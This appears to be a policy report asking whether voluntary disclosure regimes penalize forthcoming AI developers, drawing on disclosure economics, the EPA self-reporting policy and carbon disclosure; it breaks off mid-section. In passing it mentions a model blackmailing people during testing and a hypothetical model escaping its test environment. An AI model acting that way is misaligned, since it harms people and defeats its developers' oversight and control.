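# Do voluntary disclosure regimes penalize the most forthcoming AI developers?

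## What it means for disclosure to be penalized, and how to test it

A voluntary disclosure regime lets companies choose whether to publish or report information that no law requires them to give. Such regimes have covered factory violations, carbon emissions, drug trials and computer break-ins, and they now cover much of what AI companies tell the public. Their weakness is that a company that admits a problem gives regulators, plaintiffs and journalists information they can use against it. If that company is penalized for its candor while companies that keep quiet are not, candor should become rarer.

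This matters a good deal for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of what outsiders know about those models comes from the developers. They run most of the tests, decide what goes into the model card (the document on uses, tests and limits that accompanies a release), and are usually the first to know when something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. Outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks are also rare, partly because no standardized external audits exist. The European Union and California now require some disclosure, but much remains voluntary.

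Companies use that option very differently. On a 100-point index of openness, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports an average score of 40, with one cluster of companies near 75, another near 35 and a third near 15. The index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives companies only 32% for openness about their models' risks, less than for openness about capabilities. One would expect that gap if publishing bad news hurt companies, but also if good news helped sell products, which the index notes it does.

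### What counts as a penalty

A disclosure penalty is a loss that a company suffers because it disclosed and would have avoided by staying silent. If a developer's model leaks customer data, the developer will lose customers because of the leak, no matter who reports it. The disclosure penalty is only the extra loss that results from the developer being the one to report it.

The cost can come from four directions:

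- Regulatory scrutiny. Inspections, document demands and interviews take up staff time and legal fees even when the regulator finds nothing wrong.
- Sanctions, meaning fines, orders and restrictions on what the company may sell.
- Private lawsuits, in which the company's own account of a failure becomes evidence against it.
- The reactions of investors, the press and politicians, who need no legal power to do damage.

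The threat of lawsuits may discourage disclosure even before anyone sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes companies that bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on AI risk modeling also named liability as an obstacle to sharing. They suggested safe harbors, which are legal rules that shield a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. On press coverage, a Fortune (2025) article about Anthropic's report of blackmail by a model during testing warned against both hiding such results and turning each one into a sensational headline. The article conceded that nobody had worked out how to be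 open and provide context at the same time.

Competitors can also hurt a company that discloses, even though they aren't punishing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that disclosing details of how a company uses its models internally could expose its workflows to rivals or help adversaries get around its safeguards.

Openness also brings rewards, so a company can suffer a disclosure penalty and still benefit overall. The same paper lists greater trust among the benefits. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly for its transparency. Whether disclosure carries a penalty and whether it benefits a company overall therefore need separate evidence.

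### Compared with what?

People who say a company "got punished for being honest" may be making any of three comparisons, and the same company can count as punished under one but not another.

The most natural comparison is between a discloser and a silent rival whose conduct was the same, but such a rival is hard to find, especially one in the same circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. In June, OpenAI released a cybersecurity model of similar ability with far less fanfare and far less political pushback, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Anthropic's louder warnings may explain the difference in pushback. But OpenAI's model arrived more than two months later, when the capability was no longer new, and the two companies' relations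 with the government may have differed for reasons unrelated to the warnings.

A disclosure penalty is how much worse off a company is after disclosing a problem than it would have been had it stayed silent. Nobody can observe how the company would have fared if silent, so that has to be estimated. The estimate has to include the chance that an inspector, a whistleblower or a reporter would have exposed the problem anyway, and the consequences the company would then have faced.

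Regulators tend to prefer comparing violations that companies report with violations that inspectors discover. This comparison is easy because both kinds are in the regulator's files, and it shows whether the regulator treats reported violations more leniently. But it leaves out violations that no one reported or found. If most violations are of this kind, a company can get a much smaller penalty for reporting a violation and still be worse off than if it had stayed silent.

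### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose two labs each have twenty near misses in a year, meaning events that could have become harmful incidents but did not. One lab monitors its systems closely, finds fifteen of them and publishes twelve. The other finds four and publishes one. Their tallies of published incidents would differ twelvefold even though their conduct was identical. If every published incident draws the same number of hostile articles and official letters, the first lab receives twelve times as many as the second because it found and disclosed more of its near misses.

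Suppose instead that the first lab really did have twelve times as many near misses. Its tally and the resulting trouble would be the same, but the trouble might not be a penalty for disclosure. We can't tell the two cases apart from the counts, because companies that disclose a lot may have more to report, look harder for problems, or both.

This problem arises with AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that a developer can be transparent only about what it knows, and that developers alone do not fully understand the risks of their technology. A developer may therefore disclose little because it has not looked hard for risks. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on what they reveal about changes to models already in use, cautions that a low score means a lack of public disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct. According to Axios' *OpenAI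 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major lab reported cyber incidents in 2026. The number of reports per lab would be a poor guide to whose systems behaved worst. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, also assumes that dangerous findings turn up more often in more advanced projects. This seems right, since a developer can't warn that its model is good at finding software flaws until the model has that ability. The leading lab would then have more to disclose than an equally conscientious lab with less advanced models.

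A convincing test has to hold conduct and search effort fixed, or nearly fixed. Inspecting companies whether or not they report would help, because it would show what the non-reporters didn't disclose. A legal change that affects only the consequences of reporting would also help.

### Unraveling, and what stops it

According to an old argument in economics, none of this should be a problem for long. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when disclosure is free and credible, the audience treats silence as bad news, so nearly everyone discloses. Economists call this unraveling.

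Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, gives an example using student grades. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will guess that a silent student has a 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better to reveal their average. Once they do, the guess for a silent student drops to 2.45, which leads students between 2.45 and 2.9 to reveal theirs, and so on down to the bottom. The process can't stop partway because, if employers value silent students at some figure P, only students below P stay silent, so the average of that group must be lower than P.

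If AI developers lived in that world, a lab that published nothing about a dangerous capability would look worse than any lab that published something, and disclosure penalties would hardly matter. But the conditions are demanding: according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure*, disclosure must cost nothing, every firm must have relevant information, and firms must be able to predict the reaction perfectly.

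Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition in 1983. Let x be a firm's quality and c the cost of disclosing it. A firm that discloses ends up with x − c, while a firm that stays silent gets the average quality of all silent firms. The firm at the threshold T is indifferent between the two, so

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T],

where the right-hand side is the average quality of firms at or below T. If quality is uniform from 0 to 1, that average is T/2. The equation becomes T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. With c = 0.1, only firms above 0.2 disclose, or 80% of them. With c = 0.3, only firms above 0.6 do, or 40%. At c = 0.5 nobody discloses at all.

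The factor of two means that raising the cost by 0.1 silences another 20% of firms. This happens because each decent firm that goes quiet raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more respectable for the next firm. Modest disclosure penalties could therefore have disproportionately large effects. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richarson (2001) summarizes Verrecchia's later work as finding that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, since withholding precise information does them more harm. Vague or disputed safety tests would therefore make it easier for developers to stay silent.

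Ronald Dye relaxed a different condition in 1985. In his model, some firms have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, so a firm with bad news can hide among them. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) gives the threshold below which informed firms stay silent. If quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and a share p of firms has no information, the threshold is (√p − p)/(1 − p), or about 0.41 when half the firms have none. The model seems to fit AI rather well, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab tested for a danger and disliked the result or never ran the test.

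In both models the worst firms stay silent, which is somewhat reassuring because an informed audience can discount them. But Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs the same for every firm, and Smith notes that critics often object to this assumption. If the firms with the most to disclose also face the highest disclosure costs, the pattern can reverse.

Ding models such a case for AI labs. A lab has verified evidence of a hazard. Warning the public brings the lab a benefit b, because defenders can then fix the vulnerability, but a rival may also infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Let x be the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up, and K the lab's loss if it does. K is larger for an advanced lab, which has a lead to lose. The lab publishes if the cost of preparing the warning is at most b − Kx.

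In one example, b = 2, x = 50%, and K is 1 for a lab that has made little progress and 3 for an advanced lab. The less advanced lab will publish if the warning costs up to 1.5 to prepare, and the advanced lab only if it costs up to 0.5. If preparation costs are spread evenly upward from zero, the less advanced lab warns three times as often. And if 60% of hazard findings belong to advanced labs, only a third of published warnings will come from them. The rival cannot profitably speed up after every warning, because so many advanced labs would then stop publishing that a warning would no longer be strong enough evidence of a lead to justify speeding up.

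This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that public warnings are a representative sample of what the labs have found.

### When a company will report its own violation

Self-reporting means telling a regulator about one's own violation or incident before the regulator finds it. A company deciding whether to self-report weighs a certain penalty now against a larger but uncertain one later. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this choice to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. They found that self-reporting saves the authorities the expense of detecting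 the offenders who come forward and spares those offenders the risk of an uncertain sanction.

A simple condition, built on their model, says when a company will take the offer. It reports if

r + h ≤ p × f,

where r is the sanction after reporting, h is every other cost that reporting brings, p is the chance of detection and f is the sanction if the regulator finds the violation unaided.

If the penalty f is $10 million and the chance p of being caught is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $1 million. If the regulator charges companies that come forward only $0.5 million, and reporting has no other costs (h = 0), the company reports. But if h is $2 million, for lawyers, a shareholder suit and some lost customers, reporting costs $2.5 million and the company keeps quiet.

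The regulator can truthfully advertise a 95% discount for self-reporters, from $10 million to $0.5 million, while a company that accepts it is $1.5 million worse off on average than if it had said nothing. Comparing reported with discovered violations therefore shows leniency, even though the company faces a disclosure penalty relative to staying silent. Waiving the fine entirely would not remove the penalty, because reporting would still cost $2 million against $1 million for silence. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 25%, raise the fine to $25 million, or reduce h, which depends mostly on courts, customers and the press.

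The condition slightly overstates the disadvantage of reporting because it leaves out the lawsuits and bad press that also follow when a regulator uncovers a violation. If discovery brings the same $2 million in other costs, staying silent has an expected cost of 10% of $12 million, or $1.2 million, which is still less than half the cost of reporting. A risk-averse company would pay something extra for certainty, but probably not enough to cover the difference.

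The condition assumes that the company knows about its violation, but a company may prefer not to look if knowing creates legal exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises this worry about companies that turn to lawyers before safety engineers after an accident. Avoiding investigation also makes the penalty harder to measure, because the missing reports concern violations the company never investigated.

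### What mandatory rules do to voluntary disclosure

If penalties discourage voluntary disclosure, governments can require it or threaten to. Either step changes what companies volunteer and can produce patterns that look like a disclosure penalty without being one.

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, model two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each firm chooses how accurate its reports will be, and a regulator can impose a minimum standard if the firms reveal too little. The firms often reveal just enough to avoid regulation. When regulation would be fairly cheap to impose, they can avoid it only if one firm discloses more than the other. The firm that discloses less then free-rides on its rival and can end up better off. By the definition used here, the firm that discloses more still bears no disclosure penalty, because it would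 not gain by disclosing less, which would bring regulation.

Franke and Simons add to Dye's setting a requirement that firms below some quality threshold disclose their bad news. Enforcement is imperfect. The further a firm falls below the threshold, the more likely the authorities are to catch it hiding bad news, and the penalty grows with how much better its silence made it look. In their model, the worst firms comply, those just under the threshold illegally stay silent, those somewhat above it legally stay silent, and the best firms disclose by choice.

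Stronger enforcement makes more of the bad firms disclose. This raises the average quality of the firms that stay silent, so silence looks less suspicious and some firms that used to disclose voluntarily stop. For example, if half the firms are uninformed and there is no rule, the model's formulas imply that informed firms above 0.41 disclose voluntarily. If a rule requires disclosure below 0.3, with imperfect enforcement and a penalty equal to the overvaluation, only firms below 0.15 comply, and the voluntary threshold rises to 0.46. With perfect enforcement, every informed firm below 0.3 complies, and the voluntary threshold rises to 0.48.

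In this example, more firms disclose with the rule than without it, because compliance adds more disclosures than are lost from volunteers. Franke and Simons are more pessimistic. In their own numerical version, they vary how intensively the authorities enforce an existing rule and count the firms that are still silent after enforcement. Stronger enforcement reduces overall transparency, although investors' valuations become more accurate on average. The crowding out of volunteers seems to be a more robust result than the net effect on disclosure. Franke and Simons also find that a higher chance of detection increases compliance more than a heavier penalty does, because it both deters firms from hiding and exposes those that hide anyway.

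In this model, voluntary disclosure falls because silence has become more respectable, not because anyone punishes those who disclose. If AI developers published less after a transparency law took effect, that would not by itself show that they faced a greater penalty for openness.

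## Factories that report their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived fines for facilities that find, report and fix their own violations of environmental law. The program, called the Audit Policy, is useful for studying whether regulators penalize disclosure, because inspectors visit factories whether or not the factories report anything, and EPA keeps records of the visits. Researchers can therefore compare how regulators treated facilities that reported violations with how they treated similar facilities that did not.

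### What the policy offers

A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts. One depends on how serious the violation was, which EPA calls its gravity. The other recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the law, for example by putting off the purchase of a filter. EPA waives the whole gravity part for a facility that meets nine conditions, but it may still collect the savings. The conditions are that:

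- the facility found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system
- it did so voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already requires
- it told EPA in writing within 21 days
- it came forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway
- it corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days
- it took steps to prevent a recurrence
- it cooperated with the agency
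- it had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern of them across the company's sites in the past five
- the violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger and broke no existing order or settlement.

A facility that misses only the first condition still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty. The 21 days start when any employee has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, which can be before management hears of it.

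EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution if the facility meets the relevant conditions, and not to routinely ask for audit reports. It doesn't promise fewer inspections, though under its 1997 guidance it could choose to give a facility known to audit itself lower priority.

The offer is more generous when the gravity of the violation accounts for more of the penalty. Suppose a factory saved $400,000 by not installing pollution controls and would owe another $600,000 for the gravity of the violation if caught. If EPA collects the savings and waives the rest, reporting costs the factory $400,000. With a 10% chance of detection, staying silent costs $100,000 on average. Another factory saved $1,000 by not filing a form and would owe another $50,000 for gravity if caught. Reporting costs this factory $1,000, while staying silent costs $5,100 on average at the same chance of detection.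 Under the self-reporting condition given earlier, it makes sense to report the missing form but not the missing controls.

### How regulators treated facilities that reported

A company considering self-reporting had some reason to worry about how the EPA would react. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked EPA staff how they regarded self-reporters, and the answers were mixed. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said he or she would be less suspicious of a facility that reported itself, but another would be more suspicious, reasoning that mistakes in one area suggest mistakes elsewhere.

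Toffel and Short studied how regulators treated facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using records that ran to 2003. Self-reporters tend to have already had more attention from regulators than other facilities, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore matched each self-reporter with facilities in the same industry that had not self-reported but had the same number of inspections, number of violations and enforcement record in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had self-reported.

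They then followed both groups from two years before the report to five years after it, and measured how much the self-reporters' numbers changed relative to those of the facilities that did not report. This approach, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything constant about a facility, such as its location, and of trends common to both groups. It assumes that the two groups' numbers would have followed parallel trends if nobody had reported. Toffel and Short checked the two years before the reports and found no significant difference in trend.

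They looked at the number of Clean Air Act inspections per year and at one-time releases of toxic chemicals, which happen outside normal operations, such as when a tank ruptures. Good internal audits should prevent some of these accidents, so a fall in releases would suggest that a facility really was policing itself.

After reporting, the facilities had 17% fewer inspections and 20% fewer one-time releases than expected from the comparison group. Toffel and Short then split the sample by past record, counting a record as clean if regulators had neither cited the facility for a violation nor taken enforcement action against it in the year of the report or the two years before.

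| Change after self-reporting, relative to similar silent facilities | All facilities | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | −17% | −23% | −4% (not significant) |
| One-time toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7% (not significant) |

So the benefits went to facilities that regulators already had reason to trust. A facility with a poor record that reported a violation was treated roughly as it would have been anyway. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant at the 5% level for inspections (p = 0.02) and just short of it for releases (p = 0.06).

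This is disappointing for a company with a poor record, but it isn't evidence of punishment. The standard error that Toffel and Short give for this group implies a range from about 17% fewer inspections to about 10% more. So a small penalty of extra inspections is possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least on average.

The reward for a clean record is also small. Facilities in the sample had an average of 0.64 inspections a year, so a 23% cut amounts to about one fewer inspection every seven years. That alone probably wouldn't persuade many companies to report a violation. The waived fine is probably the bigger attraction, and the inspection result probably matters mainly because it suggests that regulators don't single out companies for reporting violations.

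### How far to trust these results

The finding on inspections seems fairly solid. Toffel and Short cite a 2007 study by Sarah Stafford that also found less scrutiny of participants over a two-year period. Their first draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), reported that the reduction was especially large for facilities with strong records. The journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), again concluded that regulators shifted enforcement away from self-reporters, and that these companies improved their compliance and environmental performance. The figures in the table come from the 2008 version.

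The matching used what regulators knew about each facility, which did not include violations that silent facilities kept secret. Some silent facilities presumably had nothing to report, and others may have been hiding something worse. The results therefore can't show whether a self-reporter was treated better or worse than a silent facility with the same violation. But if the silent facilities complied better overall, the finding that inspectors visited self-reporters less is even more striking.

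The environmental result is easier to doubt. A conscientious new manager may be the reason a factory starts auditing, reports what it finds and has fewer accidents. The release data are also self-reported, although better auditing would probably lead a factory to report more releases. Among hazardous waste generators in Michigan, auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

It is also unclear why past record mattered so much. Inspectors may have interpreted ambiguous signals to fit what they already believed, as people tend to do. Toffel and Short concluded that the regulators judged accurately, because accidents declined at the same facilities that got fewer inspections. That seems plausible for the groups as a whole, but regulators could still have misjudged a factory with a poor record that had reformed.

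### Who reports, and why

Companies seem to come forward mostly when they expect to get caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008), summarized in Toffel and Short's 2007 draft, reports that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or an enforcement action. Disclosure was also more likely if EPA had targeted them with a compliance incentive program, which invites a particular industry or region to audit itself.

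Such invitations can carry a threat. EPA wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to come into compliance before it and the states increased inspections. Extra attention to facilities that didn't self-report could therefore explain part of the gap between them and those that did, although Toffel and Short tried to control for these programs.

Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered. Disclosure was more likely in industries and regions with high levels of inspection. However, other research on the Audit Policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use. That research also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

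If fear of detection does drive reporting, we can infer little about companies without that fear from the friendly treatment of self-reporters. The facilities in the sample had often just been inspected, so staying silent was risky for them.

### Would it work for a serious violation?

Most violations companies disclose under the policy appear to be minor. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up over 90% of disclosed violations in the policy's early years. According to National Law Review, more than 10,000 entities have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995. About 55% of these violations fell under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which mainly requires facilities to report on hazardous chemicals. The Clean Air Act accounts for 17% and the main hazardous waste law for only 3.5%.

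Toffel and Short mention exceptions, companies that admitted to shipping hazardous waste to unauthorized sites or to operating without required air pollution controls. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), whom they cite, suggested that companies keep significant violations to themselves because they would lose more than they gain by reporting them. One would expect this if EPA can still collect the money a company saved by not complying, which tends to be trivial for a late form and large for missing equipment.

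The favorable results therefore may not carry over to grave violations. The policy gives no penalty relief for the gravest ones, and EPA screens some disclosures for criminal conduct and imminent hazards. The exclusion also covers violations that may have presented a serious danger, so even a near miss can be ineligible for relief. An AI developer deciding whether to report that a model had escaped a test environment would be more like a factory reporting a near miss than one reporting a late form.

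Toffel and Short also measured only what regulators did and how facilities performed, not lawsuits or bad press. A missing form is unlikely to lead to either, but after a toxic leak they could easily cost more than the fine.

### The policy today

The Audit Policy remains in force, and EPA's leadership wants companies to use it. In the memo *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), the agency's acting enforcement chief told staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits. The memo still allows immediate formal enforcement in emergencies that involve significant harm, and against knowing and repeated violations.

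In fiscal 2025 the agency received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). New owners get special terms for violations that began before they bought a site, and presumably find it easier to admit a predecessor's failures than their own. That year EPA also carried out nearly 8,300 inspections and concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years. Self-reporting therefore supplements ordinary enforcement but is far from replacing it.

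Observers disagree about whether that enforcement is holding up. Former officials told E&E News that the Biden administration deserved the credit for the 2025 results. Stoll and Fredrickson wrote in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that analyses by three independent groups, including their own, showed a record plunge. Cases can take years to conclude, so the number concluded can be high even while the number of new cases falls. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that if companies come to think EPA is unlikely to catch them, fewer will report their own violations, however much the agency encourages them to.

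## Voluntary carbon disclosure

A company that publishes its carbon emissions mainly has to worry about investors, who can't fine it but can sell its shares, whereas the factories in EPA's program mainly had to worry about a regulator. Since the early 2000s, some large companies have published their emissions while similar companies kept theirs private, so researchers can compare how the stock market treated the two groups.

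### What companies report, and to whom

Much of this reporting goes through CDP, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project. Every year it sends companies a questionnaire on behalf of investors. According to CDP's *Letter to the Board* (2026), over 540 financial institutions with more than $110 trillion in assets are asking over 43,000 organizations to respond this year.

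The questions cover governance, risks, targets and emissions in tons. Companies divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what a company's own plants and vehicles emit. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is nearly everything else, including emissions from its suppliers, business travel and the disposal of its products.

Responding to CDP's request is voluntary, and most companies have to pay a fee to do it. The investors behind the request see the responses. Until the end of 2024, anyone with a login could also look up a limited number of them, usually 20. Now most people without a formal relationship with CDP need a data license.

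CDP grades responses from D− to A. It explains that the grade reflects the quality and maturity of the disclosure rather than absolute environmental performance, so a heavy emitter can get a high grade. A company that ignores the request gets the label "Did not disclose". Murray's *Top investors publish list of companies that have failed to disclose* describes a campaign in which investors published lists of companies that failed to answer. First-time responders can keep a bad grade private, even from the investors.

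All this puts silent firms at a greater disadvantage and makes a first attempt at disclosure easier. The subject matter should also encourage disclosure. In Dye's model, a firm with bad news hides among firms that have nothing to disclose, but every large company has emissions, and data providers sell estimates for those that don't report. Carbon disclosure is therefore where one would most expect unraveling. Yet only around 12% of the listed firms studied in *Signaling Through Carbon Disclosure* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) disclosed their emissions.

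### Dirtier companies are worth less, but disclosers are worth more

*Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures* (Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz, 2014) is the best-known study of how the market values these disclosures. It covers S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2008, just before the EPA began requiring large emitters to report. With each company counted once per year, 38% responded to CDP publicly, 13% responded for investors only, 14% gave partial information, and 35% declined or never replied.

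Matsumura and colleagues estimated how a company's market value varied with its emissions, given its assets, liabilities and operating income. They had emissions figures only for companies that disclosed them, and those companies might differ from the rest. So they also modeled which companies would disclose, based on characteristics such as size, foreign sales and the share of the industry already disclosing, and used this model to correct their estimate.

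Each additional thousand metric tons of emissions was associated with a market value $212,000 lower, or $212 per ton. Investors would deduct about that much if they expected the company to pay $17 a ton every year forever, discounted at 8%. The difference in emissions between a company at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th corresponded to a market value $1.4 billion lower for the higher emitter.

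They then matched companies that disclosed publicly with companies that had seemed about equally likely to disclose but did not. The disclosers' median value was about $2.3 billion higher. For comparison, the median discloser in the sample was worth about $16 billion.

So investors appeared to value companies less for higher emissions but more for disclosing them. Both can be true because investors know roughly what a power company emits, and mark its shares down accordingly, whether or not it publishes a figure. Matsumura and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't disclose suffers a further discount, since investors treat its silence as a bad sign and have to spend money finding out the truth.

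We can use their two estimates to work out roughly when silence would pay. Let E be a company's true emissions, in thousands of tons, and G the figure investors would guess if it published nothing. Publishing gains the company $2.3 billion and costs it $212,000 × (E − G). Silence is then the better choice only if

E − G > 2,300,000,000 / 212,000 ≈ 10,800,

meaning that investors underestimate the company's emissions by more than 10.8 million tons. The median discloser emitted 1.07 million tons in total. Hardly any company should have kept quiet, but most did. Either the managers of most of America's largest companies were passing up billions of dollars for their shareholders, or disclosure wasn't really what made the disclosers worth more. The second seems much more likely to me than a mistake on that scale would be.

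Matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure. The gap in average value was $13.6 billion after the simplest matching, $9.9 billion after a stricter version, and between $5.1 billion and $6.4 billion after a further adjustment for remaining differences. An estimate that shrinks this much as the comparison improves would probably shrink further with a perfect comparison. Well-run companies, for example, may be both more valuable and better at measuring their emissions. Disclosers also had stronger environmental records, and researchers couldn't match companies on emissions because the non-disclosers hadn't published theirs.

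Companies that answered CDP but let only investors see the response counted as non-disclosers. But the investors who had asked for those figures had received them, so it is hard to see why they would penalize the companies for secrecy.

### Evidence from outside shocks

Some later studies come closer to showing cause and effect. *Environmental Disclosure and the Cost of Capital* (Bonetti, Cho and Michelon, 2024) examines the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which suddenly made environmental information more relevant to investors in Japan. Firms that disclosed carbon emissions saw a smaller rise in their cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding them, than firms that did not. No company had chosen to disclose because it foresaw the disaster, but those that disclosed may still have been better prepared for one.

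Bolton and Kacperczyk study a much larger sample of over 14,400 listed companies in 77 countries from 2005 to 2018. Companies that disclosed had lower stock returns. This benefits a company if it means that investors accept a lower return for holding its shares, because the company can then raise money more cheaply. The effect was strongest in North America and Asia and weakest in Europe. However, actual returns are only a rough guide to the returns investors demand, because poor business results can also lower them.

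The same study found a drawback to disclosing, as institutional investors owned less of the companies with higher disclosed emissions. This may be because some funds exclude polluters and need published figures to identify them. *Carbon Disclosure and the Cost of Capital*, a later summary by Bolton and Kacperczyk, again lists divestment by institutions as a drawback of disclosing.

The most useful evidence comes from the United Kingdom, which made carbon disclosure mandatory for listed companies in October 2013. Around 20% more firms disclosed immediately afterward, and investors demanded lower returns from these new disclosers overall. But they demanded higher returns from the heaviest emitters in the group, whose emissions were worse than investors had expected. These companies seem to have benefited from withholding their figures while disclosure was voluntary.

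This is a disclosure penalty as this report uses the term, and it fell on the companies with the worst news, as Verrecchia's and Dye's models would predict. Disclosure can therefore benefit disclosing companies on average while penalizing those whose disclosures outsiders would most like to see.

### Pressure brings disclosure, but not always candor

Many companies disclose in response to outside pressure. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies after shareholders filed resolutions against them or others in their industry. Threats of state regulation aimed at their industry had a similar effect, as did regulation of other industries. The factories were likewise more likely to come forward after an inspection.

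Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that share prices reacted positively when companies disclosed climate risks following shareholder activism. Investors may have been partly relieved that a dispute was over, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with a general penalty for openness.

Companies can also respond to pressure by publishing only what makes them look good. From 1995 the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas emissions and reductions. Under the law that created it (U.S. Code, 1992), companies certified the accuracy of their own reports and could use them to demonstrate reductions. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 entities had taken part, according to the department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006).

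Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that companies reported to this registry with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas companies that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions. Participating had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed.

A company could do this without inventing anything, by reporting its successful projects and leaving out the rest of its business. According to testimony from NRDC, an environmental group, a hundred electric companies had reported reductions from over 450 projects by 1999, while the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions were 20.3% above their 1990 level.

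The registry participants in Kim and Lyon's study tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, so they had reason to want credit for reductions. Counting registry entries would have identified them as the forthcoming companies, even though the nonparticipants had the better record. If regulators or journalists had then targeted the participants, it would have been odd to call that a punishment for honesty.

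Bad publicity can make reports less accurate too. Gipper, Sampson and Shi compared companies' reported emissions with estimates based on their output and technology. In the four years after a high-profile climate controversy, companies were more likely to underreport their direct emissions, and did so by larger amounts. Controversies over other matters had no such effect. Underreporting was greatest after events that received heavy national and international coverage, according to the Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*.

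The researchers found no systematic increase in real measures such as selling dirty plants, and the few companies that took such measures didn't underreport. This is evidence against the explanation that the gap between reported and predicted emissions came from real cuts the prediction missed. Press criticism may thus make disclosures less honest without changing their number, and counting reports would not reveal this effect.

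### ExxonMobil's climate reports in court

In 2014 ExxonMobil published two reports on climate risk after shareholders asked for them. In them, the company said it used a "proxy cost" of carbon, an assumed price per ton of emissions, to allow for future climate policy. New York's attorney general later alleged that ExxonMobil had often applied lower costs, or none, when evaluating actual projects, and that the reports therefore made it look better protected than it was.

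New York began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015 and sued in 2018 under the Martin Act, a state securities law that doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. ExxonMobil won in December 2019, when Justice Barry Ostrager ruled after a trial that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The company had used one measure to forecast worldwide energy demand and another for the expected costs of particular projects, and the judge did not find how it described them to investors misleading. No investor testified to having been misled.

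This case is a fairly good example of the cost h in the self-reporting condition given earlier. ExxonMobil paid no damages, but it spent four years on an investigation and lawsuit and handed over millions of pages of documents. An oil company that had refused its shareholders' request would have given the state no proxy cost to dispute.

However, the investigation originally concerned what ExxonMobil had known about climate change and told the public over several decades. The 2014 reports shaped the eventual case, but refusing to write them probably wouldn't have prevented the attorney general's investigation. The accusation was essentially that the company had told a half-truth. A law that punishes half-truths puts companies that disclose at more risk than companies that don't, but without one, investors would have less reason to believe voluntary disclosures.

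### Canada's greenwashing amendments

Canada is a clearer case of companies going quiet for legal reasons. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to deal with greenwashing, meaning exaggerated or unfounded environmental claims. The amendment required companies that advertised the climate benefits of their business to have "adequate and proper substantiation" based on an "internationally recognized methodology". Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue, and from June 2025 private parties could ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases.

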